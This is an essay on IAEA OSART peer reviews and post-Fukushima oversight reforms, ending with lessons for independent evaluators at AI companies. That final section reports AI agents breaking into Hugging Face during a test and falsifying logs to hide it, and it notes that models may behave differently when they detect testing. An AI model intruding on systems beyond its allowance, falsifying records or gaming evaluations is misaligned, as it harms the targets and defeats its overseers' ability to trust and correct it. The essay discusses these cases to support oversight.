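The Fukushima accident in March 2011 revived the idea of compulsory visits. That June, Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, presented a plan to ministers in Vienna in a speech published by the agency. He said the IAEA could not review all of the world's 440 reactors within a few years, so he proposed that it choose plants at random and review one in ten over about three years. Governments would consent in advance to a review of any of their plants. The IAEA would make the reports available to all its member states and send follow-up missions to check what hosts had done in response.

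On Amano's figures, the IAEA would have reviewed about 44 reactors in three years, or 15 a year, roughly twice the six or seven a year that GAO had described as typical in 1991. A country with 20 reactors could have expected about two reviews in each round and could not have directed the teams to its newest units. If the IAEA had drawn a fresh sample every three years, a reactor would still have had about a one-in-three chance of going 30 years without a review. But its operator could not have known in advance whether it would be chosen, and Amano expected this uncertainty to give operators "an additional incentive" to keep their standards high.

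Amano designed the plan to need no new treaty. According to Agence Europe's *IAEA head wants to extend stress tests*, he did not want to change the agency's status because that would require long negotiations among divided member states. In his own report on the conference (IAEA, 2011), he described "broad support" for his proposals. But The Independent reported that most members wanted safety rules to remain voluntary. Both accounts may be right, since a minister could welcome more reviews without wanting the IAEA to choose the plants.

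Random selection was dropped before the end of the summer. The first draft of an action plan, in August, still had the IAEA checking 10% of the world's reactors over three years, according to Dahl's *UN atom body wants wider nuclear safety checks*. The second draft replaced that target with at least one mission to each country with nuclear power plants (Reuters, 2011). Under the usual OSART rules, each host country would again have picked the plant.

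The second draft still committed governments to inviting reviews periodically. In the third, dated 29 August, governments were only "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" them, according to Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011). The IAEA also added "voluntarily" to the sentence about OSART missions and deleted a claim that carrying out the plan robustly would be a significant step forward for nuclear safety.

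The agency's board adopted the plan on 13 September, and the full membership endorsed it the following week. Under the final text, the IAEA needs a state's consent to publish the results of a review, whereas Amano had wanted every member government to receive them.

Diplomats gave different accounts of who had weakened the plan. One told the Associated Press that Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Argentina were the chief opponents of a stronger IAEA role and that the United States was "comfortable" with the result, according to Claims Journal (2011). Energy Daily's *Post-Fukushima UN action plan approved* reported that diplomats attributed the changes above all to American pressure. These diplomats were anonymous and may have wanted to shift the blame, but the United States stated its position openly. Its energy secretary, Steven Chu, told IAEA members that they must "maintain the central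 role of national regulators and plant operators", Eco-Business' *IAEA states back post-Fukushima nuclear safety plan* reported.

India had a particular reason to object, because Amano's plan required consent for all of a country's nuclear power plants, which would have included the eight Indian reactors closed to safeguards inspectors. This may have influenced India's position, although diplomats did not cite it in the news reports.

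Germany, France, Switzerland, Canada, Denmark, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore all wanted a stronger plan. Canada called the draft "a timid response", and Switzerland called the outcome "a considerable step backwards". Germany had decided to close all its reactors by 2022, so compulsory reviews would have been a small burden. They would have been a larger burden for France, which had one of the world's largest fleets, although as an exporter of reactors it may also have seen an advantage in stricter rules abroad. On the day the IAEA's members endorsed the voluntary plan, the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, called at the United Nations for mandatory inspections.

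### The Swiss amendment

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required states to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid "releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination". States would also have had to apply this goal to existing plants when deciding what to improve, which for an old reactor could have meant costly backup systems to contain a release. The amendment would not have given anyone a right to visit plants.

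In spring 2014, a two-thirds majority of the members voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, chaired the preparations. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), participating states wanted the conference to decide by consensus, so a few opponents could block the amendment.

Nasralla (2015) reported in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* that, according to diplomats, the United States had derailed the amendment. Opponents argued that the change would get stuck in national parliaments. Grossi warned against a "two tiered, two speed" system, which was a real risk because a treaty amendment normally binds only the states that ratify it. American and Russian officials also thought that imposing EU standards everywhere would be divisive, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian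 Opposition*.

On 9 February 2015 the members adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. It sets much the same goal for new plants. For existing ones, it calls for regular safety assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The declaration is a political commitment to guide members "as appropriate", so a government can decide that an upgrade is not practicable. But members agreed to report on how they apply the principles and to question one another at review meetings.

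Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI, said that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved" and that the resistance was mainly political, though many countries had also feared huge costs. Yet in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, he called the outcome a success for Switzerland and for nuclear safety. His first verdict fits the legal result better, because the declaration did not create the duty that the amendment would have created.

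### The European Union's directive

The EU had already adopted binding rules of this kind in July 2014, in Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom. The directive set a similar safety goal for new plants and required regulators to use that goal when considering upgrades to old ones.

The directive also requires two kinds of peer review. At least every ten years, each member state must invite foreign experts to review its regulator and safety laws, a duty it already had under a directive of 2009. European regulators agreed to set up a pool of experts for these reviews, according to the UK government's *IAEA Action Plan UK progress report* (2013). The 2014 directive added reviews of plant safety. At least every six years, states with nuclear installations must assess them on one shared topic, let the other members review the assessments, and publish the main results. The first of these reviews, on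 ageing equipment, began in 2017, and the second, on fire protection, in 2023.

A government therefore cannot refuse a review or choose an easy subject. However, the directive does not give foreign inspectors control, because they start from the host country's own assessment and only that country's regulator can order changes.

The EU could make reviews compulsory because its members had given up some sovereignty long before. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, they had agreed to common binding rules on radiation protection, and the European Commission can take a state that breaks those rules to the EU's court. Governments could also adopt the directive by a qualified majority, whereas the IAEA's members approved the 2011 plan by consensus. The EU's regulators had just reviewed one another's stress tests after Fukushima, so the method was familiar. Every state with reactors would review its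 neighbours as well as be reviewed by them, which made the duty easier to accept.

### Sovereignty, cost and candour

The sovereignty argument is partly practical, since a national regulator knows its plants all year round and can shut them down, and a visiting team's approval could blur who is responsible for safety. But states already accept safeguards inspections at times the IAEA chooses, and the US energy department pointed out that they had not given up responsibility for regulating or running their plants by doing so. Amano's reviewers would have had even less power, since they could only give advice. Under his plan, governments would mainly have lost the power to choose which plants were reviewed.

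Cost was a stronger objection to the inspections proposed in 1986 than to a sample of one plant in ten. At the 1991 price of about $60,000 a mission, the sample's 15 reviews a year would have cost about $900,000, before inflation. Finding enough experts would have been harder than finding the money. With ten outside experts on each team, the IAEA would have needed 150 experienced engineers and managers every year. The manager of the OSART programme was already worried about recruiting enough of them in the 1980s.

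Compulsion might also make hosts less candid. A manager who has asked for advice has some reason to show reviewers what is wrong, but one who is forced to receive them may reveal as little as possible. The NRC similarly feared that other countries would stop sharing information if their incident reports were made public, so it kept the reports confidential. WANO expects its members to accept regular reviews but keeps the results secret, so hosts may stay candid even when they have little choice about being reviewed.

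A voluntary system, however, lets a government hold back its weakest plants, as Russia did with its first-generation VVERs until 2025. Random selection would have largely solved this, at modest cost and without giving the IAEA power over any regulator. The safety case for Amano's plan was therefore strong, but the plan was politically weak because it depended on advance consent from governments that did not want to give it, including those of the United States, Russia and China.

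In 2026 the IAEA still reviews plants only by invitation, whereas the EU's members must begin their next joint review by 2029.

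## What hosts controlled, compared across the cases

Governments rejected random selection in 2011, so hosts kept control of which plant the foreign reviewers saw, which subjects they covered, when they came and what the public could read afterwards. Western and non-Western hosts had the same choices because the IAEA applies the same rules to everybody. By May 2022, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Iran and Belarus had together hosted 34 of the agency's operational safety missions, the same number as France alone.

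### Who invites the most reviews

The IAEA's OSART brochure lists missions by country up to May 2022. The table adds later missions from the agency's online calendar of reviews, and its totals are minimums.

| Country | Missions to May 2022 | Follow-up visits to May 2022 | Later missions | Total, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 34 | 28 | Nogent 2024 | 35 |
| China | 13 | 10 | San'ao 2025 | 14 |
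| Russia | 12 | 10 | Beloyarsk 2023, Novovoronezh 2025 | 14 |
| United States | 9 | 7 | – | 9 |
| Japan | 6 | 5 | – | 6 |
| Pakistan | 6 | 2 | – | 6 |
| India | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Belarus | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Iran | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |

France's true total is probably 36. The brochure lists no French mission after 2021, but the IAEA made a follow-up visit to the Tricastin plant in February 2025, which implies an earlier mission there.

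The totals mean little until we divide them by the number of reactors, because a country with more reactors has more to show. Russia had 35 reactors in late 2018, according to Publics.bg's *IAEA Mission* (2018), a Bulgarian site's version of an IAEA press release. China has 59, according to Nuclear Engineering International. GAO counted 111 in the United States in 1991.

- Russia: 14 missions ÷ 35 reactors = 0.40 missions per reactor
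- China: 14 ÷ 59 = 0.24
- United States: 9 ÷ 111 = 0.08

The United States has had fewer missions per reactor than China. Its fleet has shrunk since 1991, but would have to fall to about 38 reactors to match China's ratio. France has had more missions per reactor than Russia, and would need 88 reactors, far more than it has, for its ratio to drop as low as Russia's. India has had one mission, which is fewer than 0.05 per reactor even counting only the 22 reactors it had running or under construction in 2006.

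Non-Western hosts do not, as a group, invite fewer reviews than Western ones. Russia has hosted about five times as many per reactor as the United States, while India has hosted fewer than either. An average for Western countries would mostly reflect France, which had hosted 34 missions by May 2022. The United States, Japan, Germany, Canada and Britain had hosted 31 between them.

Western countries were no better than non-Western ones at keeping the promise, made after Fukushima, to host an OSART mission within three years. Amano called it a commitment in 2013 (IAEA 2013). By 2022, six countries with working reactors had hosted none since 2010: Argentina, Belgium, Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Iran and Belarus had each hosted at least one. Belgium and South Korea seem to have hosted missions since then, as the IAEA made follow-up visits to plants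 in both countries in 2024.

The total number of missions didn't rise much either. The agency had carried out 174 by June 2013, an average of almost six a year over 30 years. By May 2022 it had carried out 213, an increase of 39 in nine years, or between four and five a year. In its brochure, the IAEA claims that the lessons of Fukushima led governments to request missions more often. That may have been true for a few years, and the pandemic certainly disrupted the last two, but by the agency's own totals the pace was slower over the whole period.

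### What the ratio hides

The number of missions per reactor is a crude measure, because one mission can cover four reactors, as at Dukovany in 1989, or a head office with none. Russia's 14 missions began with one to the unfinished heating plant at Gorky, and only ten date from 2005 or later. China's ratio divides missions since 1989 by a fleet that has almost doubled since 2016, so building late makes China look reluctant to host missions.

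The ratio also leaves out the IAEA's other services. Sweden's last OSART mission before May 2022 was in 2010, yet Swedish operators have often invited the agency's SALTO teams, which check whether a plant is managing its ageing equipment well enough to keep running. The IAEA's calendar listed a SALTO mission to Forsmark for November 2023, and others went to Oskarshamn in 2024 and back to Forsmark in 2025. Pakistan also had contact with the agency beyond its six missions. In 2004 the IAEA reviewed Karachi's plans for managing a severe accident, and in 2006 it reviewed those of Chashma, Pakistan's second nuclear site. In 2009 it reviewed Chashma's calculations of how likely an accident was.

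WANO's reviews are the largest omission. Russia's Kola plant has hosted one OSART mission, in 2014, but it later received three outside teams in about two years, none of which counts as an OSART mission to the plant. WANO's Moscow Centre reviewed Kola in 2017 and returned in February 2019, World Nuclear News reported, and the IAEA team that examined Rosenergoatom's head office also visited the plant in November 2018. Bushehr has hosted one OSART mission and at least five WANO reviews of the plant or its parent company. India's regulator said in 2012 that every Indian plant had been through a WANO review, although only one had admitted an OSART team.

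The low American figure may have a similar explanation, since American operators also have their own association, INPO. So a country with a low ratio may still be getting plenty of advice, though little of it is public.

### Which plant and which subjects

A host country that invites reviewers often enough gradually loses the ability to hide a bad plant. The IAEA's calendar lists a dozen French plants that have hosted a mission or a follow-up visit, and some have hosted again after a long interval, as Paluel did with missions in 1998 and 2021. France still chooses the order in which its plants are reviewed, but it would have difficulty keeping a weak one off the list for 40 years.

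Russia has moved some way in the same direction. Since 2005 it has offered eight of its plants for review, so the main choice left to it is which reactors to offer at each site. At Novovoronezh, OSART teams have reviewed three of the four working reactors, and the fourth is the same model as one they have seen, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But they have not reviewed Kola 1 and 2 or the RBMKs at Kursk, which are awkward omissions.

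The choice of plant matters more in China and India, because each mission covers such a small part of the fleet. Outsiders can learn very little about 59 working reactors from one Pre-OSART mission since 2019, however good the report. Iran and Belarus had only one nuclear power plant each, so neither could offer reviewers a better one. Their single missions therefore revealed more about the whole national programme than any one mission to Russia or China could.

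Hosts seem to have made less use of their control over which subjects were reviewed. India and Iran both accepted all ten standard areas. Rosenergoatom's head office agreed to nine, World Nuclear News reported. The IAEA's 2022 list for such reviews has 15, but not every company needs all of them, since they include long-term operation and commissioning. The most important omissions were in Belarus, where the mission on external hazards did not compare possible sites, and in Russia, where the last two plant missions did not cover how staff learn from past events. Both omissions spared the host scrutiny on a subject where it was open to criticism, but both also had innocent explanations, and the IAEA agreed to the scope each time.

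OSART missions do not cover the reactor's design, which was the main issue at Kozloduy and contributed to the faults at Qinshan and Taishan. Reviewers could therefore cover every subject OSART offers and still miss the most serious weakness.

### When reviewers came

The usual notice of 18 to 24 months gives a host time to choose a convenient date and prepare. BelTA reported that Belarus used some of that time for a rehearsal by 15 Russian specialists. Some invitations also coincided with political needs. Bushehr's mission ended just before American sanctions returned, and Belarus invited its hazards mission after the Espoo members urged it to. This timing does not make the findings less useful to the plant.

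Follow-up visits are a better test of whether a host wanted more than the initial publicity, because the reviewers already know what to look for. Rajasthan hosted its follow-up after about 15 months. The Kalinin plant in Russia had asked for its follow-up to take place after about 18 months, and the IAEA returned almost exactly on schedule, on 29 May 2023, 15 months into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. The IAEA had made a follow-up visit to Belleville, in France, the week before.

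Other follow-ups took longer, coming after almost two years at Paks in Hungary, 26 months at Ostrovets, 35 months at Rosenergoatom and 44 months at Bushehr. The pandemic fell within the last three of these intervals, so the delays are not good evidence of reluctance. Pakistan's record is harder to excuse, since it hosted only two follow-ups after six missions. By May 2022, Russia, China, France, the United States and Japan had each hosted about four follow-ups for every five missions.

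Hosts also decided whether to call in the IAEA after something went wrong, and China apparently did not do so in its two best-known cases. It hired engineering companies when Qinshan's reactor broke in 1998 and worked with its French partners when fuel leaked at Taishan. These specialists could do work that a visiting review team could not, such as repairing the reactor or analysing its fuel, and they had no duty to publish anything.

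The United Arab Emirates invited the IAEA after a drone hit an electrical generator outside the inner perimeter of its Barakah nuclear plant on 17 May 2026. The agency's experts came from 12 to 20 October, according to Gulf News' *IAEA highlights UAE's nuclear safety measures and emergency readiness* (2026). They visited the plant, met the regulator and the operator, and examined the country's emergency plans and its response to the strike. They used the same seven conditions for nuclear safety that IAEA teams check at Ukrainian plants.

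The experts praised the response and the regulator's oversight. They also recommended stronger emergency arrangements, more resilient infrastructure and better coordination between those responsible for safety and security. This was an advisory mission, not an OSART mission. It began almost five months after the strike, much sooner than a government could normally expect an OSART team.

Barakah shows that a host can ask for a review of a particular event soon after it happens. Asking was fairly easy in this case, however, because the country had been attacked and did not have to admit a mistake. Gulf News reported the recommendations only in general terms, so readers cannot tell whether any equipment or procedure failed that day.

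### What the public can read

The next table counts the reports that the IAEA has posted online for plant missions, including missions to operators' head offices. It lists missions without a posted report separately. Like the mission totals, the counts are minimums.

| Host | Plant missions with a posted report | Without one | Other reviews with a public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6: Smolensk 2011, Kola 2014, Leningrad 2017, Rosenergoatom 2018, Kalinin 2021, Beloyarsk 2023 | Rostov 2005, Novovoronezh 2025 | Regulator 2013 |
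| China | 3: Tianwan 2004, Taishan 2017, Fangjiashan | San'ao 2025 | Regulator 2010, ageing at Qinshan 2015 |
| India | 1: Rajasthan 2012 | – | – |
| Pakistan | 1: Chashma 2004 | Karachi 2020 | Regulator 2022 |
| Belarus | 1: Ostrovets 2019 | – | Regulator 2016 and 2021, external hazards 2017, infrastructure 2020 |
| Iran | 1: Bushehr 2018 | – | Regulator 2010 |
| France | 6: Paluel 1998 and 2021, Penly 2004, Dampierre 2015, Golfech 2016, Bugey 2017 | Nogent 2024 | Regulator 2017 |
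| Lithuania | 1: Ignalina 2006 | – | Emergency planning 2012, regulator 2026 |

The six non-Western hosts together have at least 13 posted reports on plants, and France has at least six. Russia has allowed publication for at least six of its eight missions since 2011. On this evidence, a non-Western government that accepts an OSART mission is not much more likely than France to keep the result secret. Hosts could have used the 90-day rule to keep reports secret, but apparently few did.

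The missing reports do not point to a particular group of countries either. The IAEA has posted no report for Rostov in 2005, nor for Germany's Philippsburg or Japan's Kashiwazaki in 2004. Recent gaps may just be delays. In July 2024 the IAEA had not yet posted reports on the November 2023 missions to Beloyarsk and to Bohunice in Slovakia, but it later posted both. A year after the late 2024 missions to Paks and to Dukovany in the Czech Republic, it still had neither report online. So it was not unusual that there was no report on Novovoronezh by August 2025, seven months after the mission.

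A posted report may be much shorter than the one the government received. The IAEA says in its brochure that its website carries the "main conclusions" of derestricted reports. The documents for Smolensk, Leningrad, Kalinin, Tianwan, Fangjiashan, Rajasthan and Ostrovets are such summaries. They cover what the team most wanted the plant to improve but usually omit the observed facts behind each finding. Readers who want those facts depend on the host to post the complete report.

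Reports on regulators tend to be fuller. The complete findings on the regulators of China and Belarus are public. Lithuania was especially quick. An IAEA team finished reviewing its regulatory system on 29 May 2026, and VATESI, the nuclear regulator, published the report on 20 July, well before 90 days had passed. VATESI promised to send the government a plan for carrying out the report's five recommendations and eight suggestions. Lithuania had less at stake than most hosts, since it no longer runs any reactors.

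A press release gives readers much less than even a summary. In the months after the San'ao and Novovoronezh missions, press releases were the only accounts the IAEA had published. The wording can also change when others repeat it. In 2018 the IAEA's experts said that Rosenergoatom had "demonstrated a commitment to nuclear safety" and named areas for improvement. Publics.bg ran the release under a headline that Rosenergoatom "Observes the Safety Commitments", which sounds like a finding that the company had met its obligations. The IAEA later posted a report, as the company had promised.

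Follow-up visits have the least public documentation. The calendar lists more than 30 between 1998 and 2025, at plants in countries including France, the United States, Britain, Russia, China and India, and none has a separate report. In 2013, the IAEA treated Cattenom in France, Seabrook in the United States and Smolensk in Russia the same way. The lack of a separate follow-up report for Rosenergoatom or Bushehr therefore does not show that Russia or Iran asked for secrecy. According to its brochure, the agency includes each finding's status in the final mission report, but a reader who finds only the main conclusions online may not see it.

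### What changed afterwards

The IAEA's main evidence that its reviews work is a success rate of over 97% at 93 follow-up visits between 2001 and 2018, which counts findings still in progress as successes. The figure is plausible because a plant's managers can address most findings themselves, for example with better labels, clearer procedures or more training, and they know a year or more ahead exactly what the returning team will check.

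It also means the teams hardly ever gave a failing grade. The missions at Rajasthan, Bushehr and Ostrovets produced 14, 12 and 19 findings, an average of 15. If that was typical, the teams graded about 1,400 findings over the 93 visits and judged progress insufficient on only about 40, fewer than one for every two visits. Either the hosts were very diligent or the grading was generous, and we can't tell which from the overall figure.

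The graders may have been somewhat generous. The IAEA chose them and uses the result to promote the programme. The hosts had volunteered twice, first for the mission and then for the follow-up. By May 2022 the agency had made 156 follow-up visits after 213 missions, so at least 57 missions, more than a quarter, had none. Some of those missions were too recent for a follow-up, and others took place before follow-ups became standard in 1989. But a plant that had ignored its reviewers' advice would also have had good reason not to invite them back.

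The figure also gives every finding the same weight. A plant gets equal credit for relabelling its valves and for starting work on an accident programme, although the second could matter far more in an emergency. A high percentage would have hidden how serious Rosenergoatom's two unfinished findings were, one on severe accidents and the other on deaths and injuries.

After its review, Ostrovets gained an accident management programme, and reviewers closed 88% of the recommendations made to Belarus's regulator. India's government says the improvements at Rajasthan spread to other Indian plants, but in Russia reviewers kept finding the same weaknesses at one plant after another.

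It is much harder to tell whether these changes prevented accidents. Serious accidents are rare, and comparing reviewed plants with unreviewed ones would be misleading because managers who invite criticism may already run safer plants. Amano's plan to review one reactor in ten, chosen at random, would have largely removed this bias. Researchers could have compared the chosen reactors with the rest on common measures such as unplanned shutdowns and equipment failures, and after a few rounds might have learned how much difference the reviews made.

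## What the nuclear record can tell AI developers

Researchers have proposed copying parts of the nuclear oversight system for companies that develop the most capable AI models. Some proposals borrow from the IAEA's safeguards inspections, others from its safety visits or from operators' reviews of one another. In the autumn of 2026 two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to let outside evaluators examine their work. Like an OSART team, the evaluators come by invitation and cannot order changes.

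### Proposals that borrow from nuclear oversight

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2023 catalogue by Maas and Villalobos of seven kinds of international institution that researchers had proposed for AI. The IAEA was among the most common examples of a body that enforces rules. The paper's own plan resembles IAEA safeguards. Computer chips would automatically log their use, much as nuclear facilities keep operating records, and reviewers would check compliance at set intervals. The paper repeats a warning from Wasil and colleagues (2024) that international agreements are hard to enforce when relations between states are tense.

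*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers two common objections to an IAEA for AI. The first is that the main powers agreed about the nuclear danger when the IAEA began work in 1957, but do not agree about AI. According to the paper, they already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, though the risks of future models are less clear. The second objection is that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. The paper points to the huge amounts of equipment and energy needed to train a frontier model, perhaps 5 gigawatts for a single training run by 2030. That is roughly the output of five VVER-1000 reactors. Inspectors could easily find a data centre of that size, but they would still not know whether the company's staff act on warnings.

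*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) is closer to the OSART programme. It cites the IAEA's visits to assess safety culture, roughly how much weight an organisation gives to safety in its everyday work. Auditors could do the same at AI companies and review how the companies assess risks, reduce them and respond to emergencies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) is about having outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety rules, and it cites an article on WANO's peer reviews.

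American nuclear operators provide another model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes their industry as an unusually effective case of self-regulation. It centres on INPO, the association that WANO copied in many ways. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but its inspections also affect what plants pay the industry's mutual insurer. If an operator ignores both pressures, the federal regulator can revoke its licence.

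*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of this literature, found that work on national safety regulation was "quite optimistic" about building on nuclear methods. Suggestions include requiring developers to show that a risk is below a set limit and having them decide in advance which incidents to report.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

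An attack in July 2026 supports this argument. During a cybersecurity test, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Apollo Research points out that testing a finished model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

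In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. It was not yet settled who would pay the evaluators or how much they would see.

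On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

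Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see that material and tell the public what they conclude from it. These terms are more open than those of WANO, which shows its reports only to its members. They also improve on the IAEA's 90-day rule, which lets a host government keep a whole report restricted.

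Anthropic and OpenAI, however, choose their evaluators, whereas the IAEA recruits an OSART team itself. Anthropic also gives other evaluators less freedom than it gives METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. Like bank examiners, METR's staff work on site, but the examiners have a regulator's authority and the bank cannot remove them.

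On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the four organizations credible partners but argued that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

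Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, METR's proposal that developers allow private interviews with staff seems sensible. It would go further than OSART practice, since the IAEA tells reviewers not to use interviews to collect complaints.

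### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named a Chinese organisation among its evaluators, and it is unclear whether any Chinese developer has invited a foreign one. Foreigners can still test many Chinese models for dangerous behaviour, because the developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. But as with testing a reactor that someone has bought, the tester learns about the product and almost nothing about how the company monitors its unreleased models or what it did after its last incident.

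In September the US and China agreed to continue what the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

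This resembles the early stages of nuclear cooperation after Chernobyl. That cooperation began with a convention on warning of accidents and led to the Soviet-American exchange of inspectors in 1989. The United States and China have announced no such exchange for AI companies.

Even the warning channel needs more work. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

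When President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, over Chinese objections. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

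The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese magazine Caixin three days earlier that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government appears to have announced results by the end of the month.

### Does the analogy hold?

An accident at one nuclear plant damages the whole industry's reputation, and WANO's founders acted on that after Chernobyl. AI companies have some of the same interest in preventing each other's accidents. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and by the end of September OpenAI's competitors were signing the accord too. But competitors may also gain from an AI company's accident, because its customers can switch to them, while electricity customers can rarely choose which reactor supplies them.

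AI companies also lack INPO's other supports. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports an argument that nuclear operators keep regulating themselves partly because they fear stricter rules. President Trump has vowed not to allow rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential" of AI, so an American developer has less to fear from ignoring its evaluators than a nuclear operator has from ignoring INPO.

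OSART missions do not review the reactor's design, so a plant can admit engineers from rival countries without revealing its designers' secrets. Anthropic similarly withheld its model architecture from METR. Leaving out design puts some serious faults outside a review's scope, such as the one that broke Qinshan's reactor in 1998. This drawback may be greater in AI. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For instance, how a company rewards a model during training may affect whether the model learns to cheat.

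Competition also makes peer review harder for AI companies. Most nuclear plants sell their power at home or to neighbouring countries, so a Slovak engineer who visits a Chinese plant is no threat to its sales. AI companies compete for the same customers around the world, and if they copied WANO, Anthropic would have to let in OpenAI's engineers. Independent nonprofits avoid this problem, and Anthropic wants evaluators that hold no equity in the company. But fewer of their staff have probably run systems like the ones they judge, and that experience is the main strength of WANO's reviewers. Still, China accepted French and Russian experts at Fangjiashan even though the three countries compete to export reactors.

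The lack of agreed standards is a more serious problem. An OSART reviewer can make a finding only if an international standard supports it, whereas evaluators at an AI company may have to rely on rules that the company wrote and can rewrite. Even an outside authority may relax an inconvenient rule. According to Framatome, the Chinese regulator more than doubled a shutdown limit at Taishan as the readings rose.

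However, the IAEA sent out its first OSART team when few countries treated its standards as binding. In 1991 experts compiled what foreign teams had found at first-generation Soviet reactors into a common list of issues. AI evaluators could build a shared list in the same way if companies let them compare findings.

An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, a problem that reactor engineers do not face when they test a diesel generator. This is a further reason for evaluators to study records of ordinary use as well as test results.

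The greatest obstacle to reviews between rival states is that AI is harder than nuclear power to separate from weapons. India could keep eight power reactors off its civilian list and let the IAEA review two others. An AI developer has no equivalent of a civilian reactor, because a model that finds software faults for its customers can also find them for an army. A thief who copied the weights would get both uses. A list of weak points in an AI company's internal controls could also help a foreign spy steal a model, whereas a nuclear plant's fire doors are of little interest to a spy.

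A review that avoids weights and training methods would reduce this risk, but a government would also have to trust the reviewers' employer. India reportedly let WANO teams into reactors that were closed to the IAEA's safeguards inspectors. If the same holds for AI, governments may be more willing to admit a body that only gives safety advice than one that also checks compliance with a treaty. An IAEA for AI that did both, as some proposals suggest, could therefore make safety visits harder to arrange.

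Speed is a more practical difference. Nuclear reviews take a year or more to arrange and come years apart. AI companies release new models every few months, so a report could be out of date before anyone read it. Evaluators embedded in a company largely solve this problem when they come from its own country. For foreign evaluators, frequent short visits may be more realistic.

### What a visit to an AI laboratory could cover

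Radiation protection and chemistry have no obvious counterpart at an AI company, but most of the other standard OSART areas do.

| OSART area | What reviewers could examine |
|---|---|
| Leadership and management for safety | Who can stop a training run or delay a release, and whether anyone ever has |
| Training and qualification | How the company prepares the staff who watch for dangerous behaviour |
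| Operations | Whether monitoring covers every model in use inside the company |
| Technical support | How staff approve and record changes to test environments |
| Operating experience feedback | What the company changed after its own incidents and those of others |
| Emergency preparedness and response | Drills for shutting down agents and warning people outside |

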